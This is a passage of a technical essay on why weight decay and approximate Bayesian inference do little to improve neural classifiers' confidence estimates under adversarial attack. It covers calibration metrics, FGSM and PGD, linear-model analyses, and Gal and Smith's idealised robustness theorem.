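# Why weight decay and approximate Bayesian inference fail to improve confidence estimates of neural networks under adversarial attack

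## Confidence, calibration, adversarial inputs and the two techniques

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of probabilities, one for each possible class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the network's confidence. Engineers want to use confidence to decide when to rely on a prediction. When confidence is low, a self-driving car can fall back on other sensors and a hospital can pass a scan to a doctor.

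Weight decay and approximate Bayesian inference often make a neural network's confidence more trustworthy on ordinary test data. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, while approximate Bayesian inference replaces a single trained network with an average over many plausible ones. Neither technique offers much protection against deliberately altered inputs, on which networks using either one still give wrong answers with high confidence.

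### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, a logit $z_k$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and confidence is the largest of them:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \hat p = \max_k \hat p_k .$$

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence about 80 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

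$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. The probability runs over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which matters a great deal here. Calibration belongs to a network *together with a source of inputs*. If the source changes, the definition promises nothing.

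No finite test set can check this condition at every value of $p$, so in practice people sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. With $n$ predictions and $B_m$ the set that falls into bin $m$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into three bins. The first holds 50 predictions with average confidence 0.95, and 45 are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. The second holds 30 with average confidence 0.75, and 18 are right, so the gap is 0.15. The third holds 20 with average confidence 0.55, and 11 are right, so there is no gap. The ECE weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions, which gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.07, or 7%.

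A classifier with a low ECE can still be useless. With ten equally common classes, for example, a classifier that assigns 10% to every class on every input has an ECE of zero. ECE is also an average over the test set, so regions with few test points barely affect it. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) note in *Calibrated and uncertain?* that data typical of the training set dominate global calibration measures in general, while outliers have little effect.

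### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The usual measure of size for images is the max norm, which allows every pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. In the formulation of Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, the attacker looks for the change $\eta$ that does the most damage within the budget:

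$$\eta = \arg\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\eta,\, y),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $y$ its true label and $L$ the classifier's loss. The loss is normally cross-entropy, $-\log \hat p_y$, the penalty that most classifiers minimise in training. It keeps growing as the probability of the true class falls towards zero, so an attacker who maximises it has no reason to stop once the label flips. With two classes, pushing the true class towards zero is the same thing as pushing confidence in the wrong class towards one. High confidence on wrong answers is thus partly a product of the attacker's objective.

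Finding the exact maximum is hard, but a good approximation is cheap. For a small change, the loss is roughly $L(x,y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x L$, and the best move under a max-norm budget is to shift every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction in which the loss rises. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

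$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x,y)\bigr).$$

In early tests of FGSM, networks misclassified most of the altered images with high confidence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made a maxout network, a type of neural network popular at the time, misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on preprocessed images gave an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

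FGSM trusts a straight-line approximation over the whole distance $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ instead, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\bigr).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the result back inside the budget. For the max norm, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works, and that the iterated version gives better attacks. Surviving only FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

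A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the weights, and can compute the gradients above directly. A black-box attacker has only limited access, such as being able to send inputs and read outputs.

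An adaptive attack has white-box access and is also tailored to the defence. If a classifier makes random choices at prediction time, as several Bayesian methods do, the gradient from a single run is noisy. The standard adaptation is to attack the loss of the averaged prediction, $L(\mathbb{E}[\hat p(x)], y)$, because the user will act on that prediction. Some defences also produce obfuscated gradients, which are zero or uninformative. PGD then stalls, and the network looks robust even though a better search would still find adversarial examples. According to Feng and colleagues, adaptive attacks, or just careful implementations of known attacks, have broken many proposed defences.

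### Weight decay as Bayesian inference at a single point

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights $w$ to the training loss, usually half the sum of their squares times a constant $\lambda$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $r$ then becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - r\lambda)\,w - r\,\nabla_w L(w),$$

so each step shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction before the data push it anywhere, which is where the name comes from.

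Weight decay's effect on confidence is easiest to see in the last layer. In a two-class problem, a logit difference of 4 gives a confidence of 98.2%. Halving the last layer's weights and biases reduces the difference to 2 and the confidence to 88.1%, without changing the prediction. Without a penalty, training tends to raise confidence. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in them.

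The same penalty has a Bayesian reading. Start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and let it be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data $D$ to give the posterior, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$. For independent training examples, the negative logarithm is

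$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \;+\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|w\|^2 \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss summed over the training set. The second is weight decay with $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$. Minimising the penalised loss therefore finds the single most probable weight setting under the posterior, and stronger decay corresponds to a narrower prior. (If the loss is an average over $n$ examples instead of a sum, $\lambda = 1/(n\sigma^2)$.)

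Weight decay and approximate Bayesian inference are more closely related than they look, since both can start from the same prior and the same data. Weight decay keeps only the peak of the posterior, discarding all other information about it, including how wide it is and whether quite different weights would have fitted the data nearly as well.

### Averaging over the posterior

Full Bayesian inference keeps all of it. To predict the label of a new input $x$, it averages the predictions of every weight setting, each weighted by its posterior probability:

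$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t).$$

In practice, people compute the sum on the right, using $T$ samples $w_1, \dots, w_T$ from the posterior. If three samples give a class probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10, the averaged prediction is 0.68. Disagreement between the samples lowers the confidence, which cannot happen with a single network.

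The integral has no exact solution for a neural network of any useful size, and the methods differ in what they substitute for the posterior.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to exact Bayesian inference. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape, simulates a particle that rolls across it with repeated random kicks, and records the particle's positions. Given enough time, these positions are samples from the true posterior. HMC needs so much computation that Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, which is tiny by modern standards. It therefore serves mainly as a reference for judging faster methods.

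Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The common mean-field version gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, which doubles the number of quantities to learn and ignores all correlation between weights. A newer variant, function-space variational inference, applies the same search to the functions that the weights produce.

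Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Ordinary dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at test time, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats each resulting network as one sample from the posterior. Formally, this is a crude form of variational inference.

The Laplace approximation starts from the weights found by training with weight decay. It measures how sharply the penalised loss curves upward around them and fits a Gaussian with matching curvature, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. It needs no retraining, and practical versions often cover only the last layer. But it describes the posterior around only one peak and misses any others.

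*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that comparisons with HMC show low-compute approximations often differ substantially from the posterior. When a Bayesian network fails under attack, the fault could therefore lie with the approximation or with the Bayesian approach itself. Tests that include HMC can help distinguish the two.

### Two sources of uncertainty

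Averaging gives more than a softer confidence figure, because the samples also show *why* a prediction is uncertain. The usual measure is predictive entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal shares. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1 bit. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

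$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_w\,p(y \mid x,w)\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\,H\bigl(p(y \mid x,w)\bigr)}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual samples and reflects ambiguity in the data, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The second part is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures how much the samples disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove.

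Suppose two posterior samples both give a class a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit, all of it data uncertainty. If one sample instead gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average and total are unchanged, but each sample has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are disagreement between the samples. If both give 0.99, the total is 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero, whether the class they agree on is right or wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either part depending on the class of model.

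### Why people expected both techniques to help

The case for weight decay began in 2017, when Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks were more accurate than their predecessors but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class set of small photographs, LeNet, a small older network, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet had 16.53%. Practitioners had also come to use less weight decay over time. When Guo and colleagues trained the ResNet with varying amounts of it, calibration kept improving as decay increased, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. The error rose slightly at the highest values, which they thought might be due to trouble with optimisation. They did not claim to have shown causation. They also found that temperature scaling, a much simpler method that divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, reduced the ECE of the same kind of ResNet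 to 1.26%.

The clean-data benefit still holds up. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on four quite different tasks, with no weight decay and with an amount chosen on validation data. The results for single networks were:

| Task | ECE, no decay | ECE, tuned decay | Error, no decay | Error, tuned decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
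| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.058 | 0.012 | 8.08% | 4.91% |
| NCI1 (chemical compounds) | 0.143 | 0.042 | 19.02% | 20.10% |
| Covertype (forest survey data) | 0.007 | 0.003 | 3.25% | 3.39% |
| AG News (text) | 0.103 | 0.045 | 12.09% | 9.96% |

ECE fell by more than half on every task, even on the two where error rose slightly. But networks that classify the nodes of a graph can be underconfident, and *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) improves their calibration by reducing weight decay in the last layer. Changing it across the whole network often reduces accuracy substantially. Weight decay seems to adjust the general level of confidence more than it helps identify which predictions are wrong.

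The Bayesian case rested more on an argument. Training data pin down what a network does near the data. Further away, many weight settings that fit the data equally well should give different answers, so the posterior average should flatten out and mutual information should rise. Early work on detecting attacks added the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural inputs are found. If so, an attacked image should announce itself through high epistemic uncertainty. (Tests of that prediction have mostly gone against it.)

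Estimating a coin's bias illustrates the ideal behaviour. With a flat prior on the bias, the estimated probability of heads after $s$ heads in $N$ tosses is $(s+1)/(N+2)$. This is 1/2 before any toss and 2/3 after a single head, whereas fitting the data alone would give 1 after that head. A Bayesian classifier should behave similarly at every point of input space, with its predicted probability moving back towards 1/2 wherever it has no data.

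Grefsrud and colleagues tested whether six practical methods behave this way, using artificial two-class data in the plane, where they knew the true probability at every point. All six were reasonably well calibrated where most of the data lay. On test points far outside the data, two methods that do not use neural networks, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, generally became more uncertain. The neural methods did not do so consistently, and the spread of predictions from Monte Carlo dropout was close to zero. This widely used approximation therefore failed at the first step of the argument, on points that were far from the data but not adversarial. The researchers tested neither HMC nor the Laplace approximation, and they caution against generalising beyond their few datasets.

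Recent papers are more favourable about the gains from Bayesian methods on clean data. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) says Bayesian networks are often better calibrated than ordinary ones, but *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) says wrong modelling assumptions and approximate inference often limit the gain in practice.

### What a defence might deliver

"Better confidence under attack" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A defence might keep the predicted labels correct. It might let some labels go wrong but give those labels low confidence, so that the system can reject them. This is called selective prediction, where the system answers only if its uncertainty is below a threshold. Or the defence might keep confidence calibrated, so that it matches accuracy on attacked inputs, whatever that accuracy is.

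Three hypothetical ten-class networks each classify 100 attacked images. Network A gets 60 right and assigns 95% confidence to all 100. Its accuracy is fairly good, but its confidence does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and its ECE is 0.35. Network B gets 10 right and always assigns 10% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it is no more accurate than random guessing. Network C gets 50 right at 70% confidence and 50 wrong at 40%. A 50% threshold would reject every mistake and keep every correct answer, which is ideal for selective prediction, but its ECE is also 0.35.

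Real networks can also become more accurate on adversarial examples and still be confident in their errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on both clean and adversarial examples, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

Calibration under attack is also the hardest of the three to define properly. Clean test inputs are sampled from a fixed distribution, but the distribution of attacked inputs depends on the attacker's method, budget and knowledge, and a white-box attacker can change it in response to the network's confidence. An ECE measured against FGSM at one value of $\varepsilon$ describes calibration under that attack at that value, and a different attack on the same network can produce a quite different ECE.

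## Weight decay in linear models and in deep networks

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier that produces a confidence, and the strongest attack on it has an exact formula. The model has one layer and two classes. It computes a single logit, $z = w^\top x + b$, and gives one class a probability of $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the other class the remainder. FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so each pixel contributes $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of its weight and the logit moves by

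$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

No other attack within the budget shifts the logit more, because the logit is exactly linear in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this formula. With $n$ pixels and a mean absolute weight of $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, so in a large image many changes too small to notice can add up to a big change in the logit.

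### Shrinking the weights

Take an image of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, with a mean absolute weight of 0.04 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Suppose the clean logit is 4, which means 98% confidence in the right class. The attack shifts the logit by 784 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 7.84, to −3.84, and the model is now 98% confident in the wrong class. Halving every weight, and the bias with them, gives the second row:

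| Weights | Clean logit | Confidence, clean | Attacked logit | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.98 | −3.84 | 0.98 |
| Halved | 2 | 0.88 | −1.92 | 0.87 |

The label still flips. An attack succeeds whenever $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ exceeds the size of the clean logit, and halving the weights halves both.

Shrinking the weights also doesn't make confidence more useful for distinguishing the attacked image from the clean one. In a two-class model, confidence depends only on the size of the logit, so halving every logit leaves all inputs in the same order of confidence. For any rejection threshold on the original model, a lower threshold on the shrunken model rejects exactly the same inputs, so shrinking the weights does not improve selective prediction here. It narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy on attacked images from 0.98 to 0.87, but only by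 lowering confidence on all inputs. Shrinking the weights further would eventually bring confidence down to 50% on every input.

If the original model was overconfident on clean data, 88% may well be the more accurate figure. Weight decay can thus fix calibration on ordinary test data without making the model any harder to attack.

### Turning the weight vector

However, weight decay acts during training, so a model trained with it usually ends up with weights that point in a different direction, rather than the same weights divided by a constant. This change in direction can help.

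Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain why. They write the logit as $\|w\|\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the signed distance from the input to the decision boundary. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the training loss for one example is

$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{-\|w\|\,y\,d(x)}\bigr).$$

The norm $\|w\|$ sets how sharply this curve bends. When it is large, correctly classified points cost almost nothing, and training adjusts the boundary to suit the few points on the wrong side. When it is small, the loss is close to $\ln 2 - \tfrac12\|w\|\,y\,d(x)$, a straight line, so every training point pulls on the boundary equally. Minimising the loss then amounts to maximising the average distance between the data and the boundary. For two classes of equal size with means $i$ and $j$, that average is

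$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac12\,\|j - i\|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two means. The best value is $\theta = 0$, which belongs to the nearest-centroid classifier, the one that assigns each input to the closer class mean. Strong decay turns the weights towards it.

A large $\theta$ need not lower test accuracy, which is the main point of *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016). Images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others, and a boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance without crossing much data. In the paper's example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points. But if all of that tilt is away from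 the line between the class means, the average distance to the boundary shrinks by a factor of about six, by the formula above.

Some tilt improves accuracy, because the nearest-centroid classifier is rarely the most accurate one. Tilt beyond what the most accurate linear classifier needs comes from overfitting, and Tanay and Griffin call the adversarial examples it creates "type 2". Regularisation can remove these without reducing accuracy, but removing the rest makes the classifier less accurate. Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines, which are closely related to logistic regression, on pairs of MNIST digits. Heavy regularisation gave the greatest distance to the boundary, light regularisation gave the lowest training error, and intermediate regularisation gave the lowest test error.

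They also dispute that high dimension explains the vulnerability. If the attack's shift in the logit grows with the number of pixels, so does the clean logit, and only their ratio matters. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side. The attack needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits looked just as conspicuous as before. The argument seems right to me for a fixed pattern of weights. Halving the weights doesn't change the ratio either, though changing the direction of the weight vector can.

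### Early tests, and why researchers set decay aside

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained linear MNIST classifiers with three strengths of L2 decay and measured the distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Decay $\lambda$ | Test error | Distortion needed |
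|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 |

Decay more than doubled the distortion an attacker needed and nearly tripled the error rate. Shrinking the weights alone could not have done this, so the direction of the weight vectors must also have changed. Attacks also transferred unevenly between the classifiers. The classifier with $\lambda = 0.01$ misclassified 11.7% of the images built to fool the classifier with the least decay, only slightly more than the 10% of unaltered training images it misclassified. Still, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network they studied, and those examples often fooled networks with other settings or other training data. They concluded that overfitting by a particular model could not fully explain these examples.

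Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with L1 decay, which penalises the sum of absolute weights. The comparison is natural because that sum is what sets the size of the FGSM shift. For logistic regression, training on FGSM examples means minimising the average of

$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)}\bigr),$$

whereas L1 decay adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ outside the logarithm. Inside, the penalty fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide enough margin. Outside, it never fades. They argued that L1 decay therefore overestimates what an attacker can do, and more so with many classes or many layers. In a maxout network on MNIST, adversarial training worked well at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% training error. Smaller coefficients brought no regularisation benefit.

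### The case for a second look

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, thought this dismissal was premature. They pointed out that it rested on one figure from one network, and that Goodfellow and colleagues had reported no test of weight decay on logistic regression itself. Later researchers repeated the conclusion, tried only small penalties mixed with other regularisers, or ruled out any defence that seriously reduced clean accuracy.

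So they went back to logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s, where Goodfellow and colleagues had reported 99% error under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$:

| Model | Clean error | FGSM error |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of class means as weights, no training | 5.2% | 60% |
| Same starting weights, then training with L2 decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 decay ($\lambda = 3.25$) | about 4% | 64% |
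| Random start, L1 decay ($\lambda = 3.25$) | about 4% | 43% |
| Training on FGSM examples | about 4% | about 29% |

Decay contributed little to the improvement from 99% to 59% in that run, since the starting weights had already achieved nearly all of it. But those starting weights are the nearest-centroid direction, and L2 decay from a random start moved the weights most of the way to that direction on its own. L1 decay did better against FGSM, as the shift formula would suggest, and with $\lambda = 32$ it cut the FGSM error to 25%. Galloway and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from one such score. Their model trained on FGSM examples fell to chance accuracy when an attacker set a small number of well-chosen pixels to full brightness, while the model with L2 decay held up reasonably well against both attacks.

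Their theoretical argument contrasts weight decay, which acts by scaling, with adversarial training, which acts by translation. Against an attacker with a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, adversarial training replaces $y\,d(x)$ in the loss with $y\,d(x) - \varepsilon$, which is equivalent to moving every training point a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side of the boundary. Weight decay flattens the loss curve without moving the points. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, adversarial training pushes all the data onto the wrong side and becomes unstable, whereas too much decay only makes the model underfit. They concluded from this that decay is the sounder method.

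That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Graceful failure at extreme settings is a real advantage, but translation, unlike weight decay, builds the attacker's budget into the training objective. A penalty on weight size can move the boundary away from the data, but it does not account for how far the boundary must move to resist the attack.

### Deep networks

Shrinkage has an even stronger effect on confidence in a deep network. Galloway and colleagues consider a network of $l$ layers without biases or batch normalisation, with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies every logit by $c^l$. Halving the weights of a four-layer network therefore divides its logits by 16, which reduces a two-class confidence of 98% to 56%. This is identical to temperature scaling, so no prediction changes on clean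 or attacked inputs.

The same point applies to Szegedy and colleagues' proposal to penalise each layer's Lipschitz constant, the most the layer can stretch a change in its input. A small constant for the whole network limits how far an attacker can move the logits. But Galloway and colleagues object that scaling down the output lowers the constant and shrinks the gaps between the logits as well, so no decision boundary moves.

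Any real protection must again come from turning, and the evidence for it is weaker in deep networks. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with weight decay of 0.0001 and of 0.1. The stronger decay lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. They then adjusted each network's softmax temperature so that its median confidence on clean test images was 0.95, which removes the effect of shrinkage and leaves only the effect of turning. Next, they altered one example of each digit until the network gave a chosen wrong class a probability of 0.95. Fooling the network with stronger decay took larger changes, which also looked more meaningful to people. The attack still reached 95% confidence in the wrong class on both networks.

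Tanay and Griffin did not expect this to scale. In their experience, decay helped less as models became more non-linear.

Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without L2 decay. Both versions apparently trained on PGD examples, so the comparison measures what decay adds to adversarial training, not its effect alone. For PGD budgets below 16/255, decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy, and 6.8 at most. Above that budget the network without decay did better, but accuracy was only about 15% by then. When 26% of pixel values were randomly swapped, the small network with decay scored 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for a much larger adversarially trained network.

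### Later work on decay and robustness

Recent theory tries to connect weight decay with robustness through the geometry of ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many small regions of input space. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) define local complexity as the density of the borders between these regions near the data. They prove that, up to correction terms and a factor that depends on the later layers, local complexity bounds the average size of the network's gradient, which FGSM and PGD exploit. They also argue informally that, under assumptions about late training, local complexity is at most a multiple of $\log(1/\lambda)$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 would halve that limit. In a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity fell late in training as robustness rose.

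Small gradients are not enough by themselves because, as in the worked example, halving the logits halves the gradients too. Patel and Montúfar's guarantee against adversarial examples, which covers networks with a single input, requires the gradient to be small *relative to the margin*, meaning the size of the clean output. Weight decay therefore has to reduce the gradient proportionally more than the margin.

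The clearest gains come from combining decay with adversarial training, which suffers from robust overfitting: accuracy on attacked validation images peaks and then declines as training continues. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found that a small fixed $\lambda$ allowed this decline and a large one stopped the network from fitting the data. Even the best fixed value left some of the problem in place. This fits with the statement in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) that common countermeasures to ordinary overfitting help little here. Ghiasi and colleagues instead reset the penalty at every step,

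$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|}{\|w_t\|},$$

which keeps the pull of the decay in constant proportion to the pull of the data. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 45.19% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.53% to 27.15% on CIFAR-100, at a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy rose as well. Across six datasets the gains under attack ranged from 0.5 to 6.9 points. Decay is plainly useful in this role, but adversarial training supplies the basic robustness.

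*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, like weight decay, may remove the tilt along directions of low variance. If so, both methods correct the same fault, and adversarial training does so more directly.

Much current research on weight decay has other aims. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, study how it affects training dynamics, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a variant that lowers the final loss of language models. Weight decay can be read as a Gaussian prior under plain gradient descent, but Chen and colleagues note that with AdamW, an optimiser common in large-model training, it seems to act more like a cap of $1/\lambda$ on the size of each weight.

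### How little of this measures confidence

Nearly all of these experiments report accuracy under attack, or the distortion needed to cause an error. None takes a deep network without adversarial training, varies only the strength of weight decay, and records the network's confidence in its mistakes under a fixed attack budget. The LeNet test comes closest, but it sets the confidence in advance and measures the distortion.

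The available confidence figures mostly compare different kinds of model. In the MNIST tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of FGSM examples wrong with an average confidence of 79.3%. The maxout network had an error rate of 89.4% and a confidence of 97.6%. Training it on images with random noise, another generic regulariser, barely changed these figures, which were 86.2% and 97.3% with one type of noise and 90.4% and 97.8% with another. The exception was a shallow radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a learned centre. It generalised poorly and got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence was only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Its outputs fall towards zero away from the centres because of the form of the model, not because of a penalty on the weights.

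Galloway and colleagues measured confidence on fooling images, which are random noise that an attacker alters so that the network will classify it as a chosen class. When they altered the noise in a single step, their small network with weight decay never reached 50% confidence in the chosen class at a budget of 16/255, which is close to the budget at which the attack most often changed the label. The large adversarially trained network was more than twice as confident at every budget. But the two networks also differed in size, architecture and training, so weight decay may not be the cause of the difference in confidence.

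Ghiasi and colleagues tracked both accuracy and cross-entropy loss on attacked validation images. With weak decay, both worsened late in training, the loss more than accuracy. This can happen when a network assigns less and less probability to the true class on images it already misclassifies. Stronger decay reduced the deterioration, so it may limit confidence in wrong predictions during adversarial training. This evidence is indirect, because cross-entropy depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and the lower loss could also come from better predictions.

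## Proofs that ideal Bayesian networks resist attack, and what they assume

Unlike weight decay, Bayesian averaging is supported by two theorems showing that an ideal version of it defeats attacks. The first rules out confident mistakes. The second shows that the gradients FGSM and PGD follow vanish when averaged over the posterior. Both theorems helped spread the idea that Bayesian networks are inherently robust, but it remains an open question whether any real network comes close to meeting their conditions.

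### Gal and Smith's theorem

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) count an input as adversarial only if the network classifies it confidently. The input can be far from the training data, like an image of random noise that the network labels a dog. It can also be a slightly altered copy of an input that the network confidently put in a different class. If the cut-off for confidence is 90%, an altered image that gets the wrong label at 60% does not count. The theorem is therefore about selective prediction. It guarantees that the network will have low confidence in its mistakes, but not that its labels will stay correct.

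The proof covers binary classification by a network whose output $p$, the averaged probability of class 1, varies continuously with the input. The network confidently predicts class 1 when $p > 1-\gamma$ and class 0 when $p < \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed tolerance for which Gal and Smith suggest 0.1.

Every network in the posterior must fit the training data perfectly, outputting exactly 1 on inputs of class 1 and exactly 0 on inputs of class 0. The training labels must therefore be unambiguous, meaning that no input carries both labels.

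These conditions alone would allow a useless network that rejects everything except exact copies of its training images, since such a network has no adversarial examples. Gal and Smith rule this out by requiring the network to have every invariance of the data, meaning that if a change to an image never alters the correct label, it must not alter the network's output either. Shifting a digit sideways is such a change, but turning it upside down isn't, because a 6 becomes a 9. A network that fits one picture of a 7 then fits all its shifted copies too, so the proof can treat those copies as extra training points. This augmented training set may be infinite, but it is used only in the proof, not for actual training.

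Because $p$ is continuous and equals 1 at a training point $x$ of class 1, it stays above $1-\gamma$ in a ball of some radius $\delta_x$ around $x$. The network therefore still confidently predicts class 1 throughout that ball. The same holds for class 0.

The last condition covers everything outside the balls. There, the mutual information between the label and the weights must exceed $H(\gamma)$, the entropy of a prediction right at the cut-off, which is 0.47 bits for $\gamma = 0.1$. Total entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so

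$$H(p) \;\ge\; I(y;w) \;>\; H(\gamma) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma < p < 1-\gamma .$$

Any input therefore lies either in a ball, where the network's prediction matches a nearby training point, or outside all the balls, where the network's confidence is below 90%, so no input can be adversarial.

### How much the theorem assumes

The proof depends almost entirely on the condition outside the balls, which Gal and Smith assume rather than derive. They acknowledge this and stress that they have not proved that such a network exists. Taken literally, the condition cannot hold. At the edge of a class 1 ball, continuity keeps $p$ at $1-\gamma$ or above, so the entropy there, and therefore the mutual information, is at most $H(\gamma)$. The condition is easy to repair, since the proof only needs $p$ to lie between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$ outside the balls, but assuming this comes close to assuming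 the conclusion.

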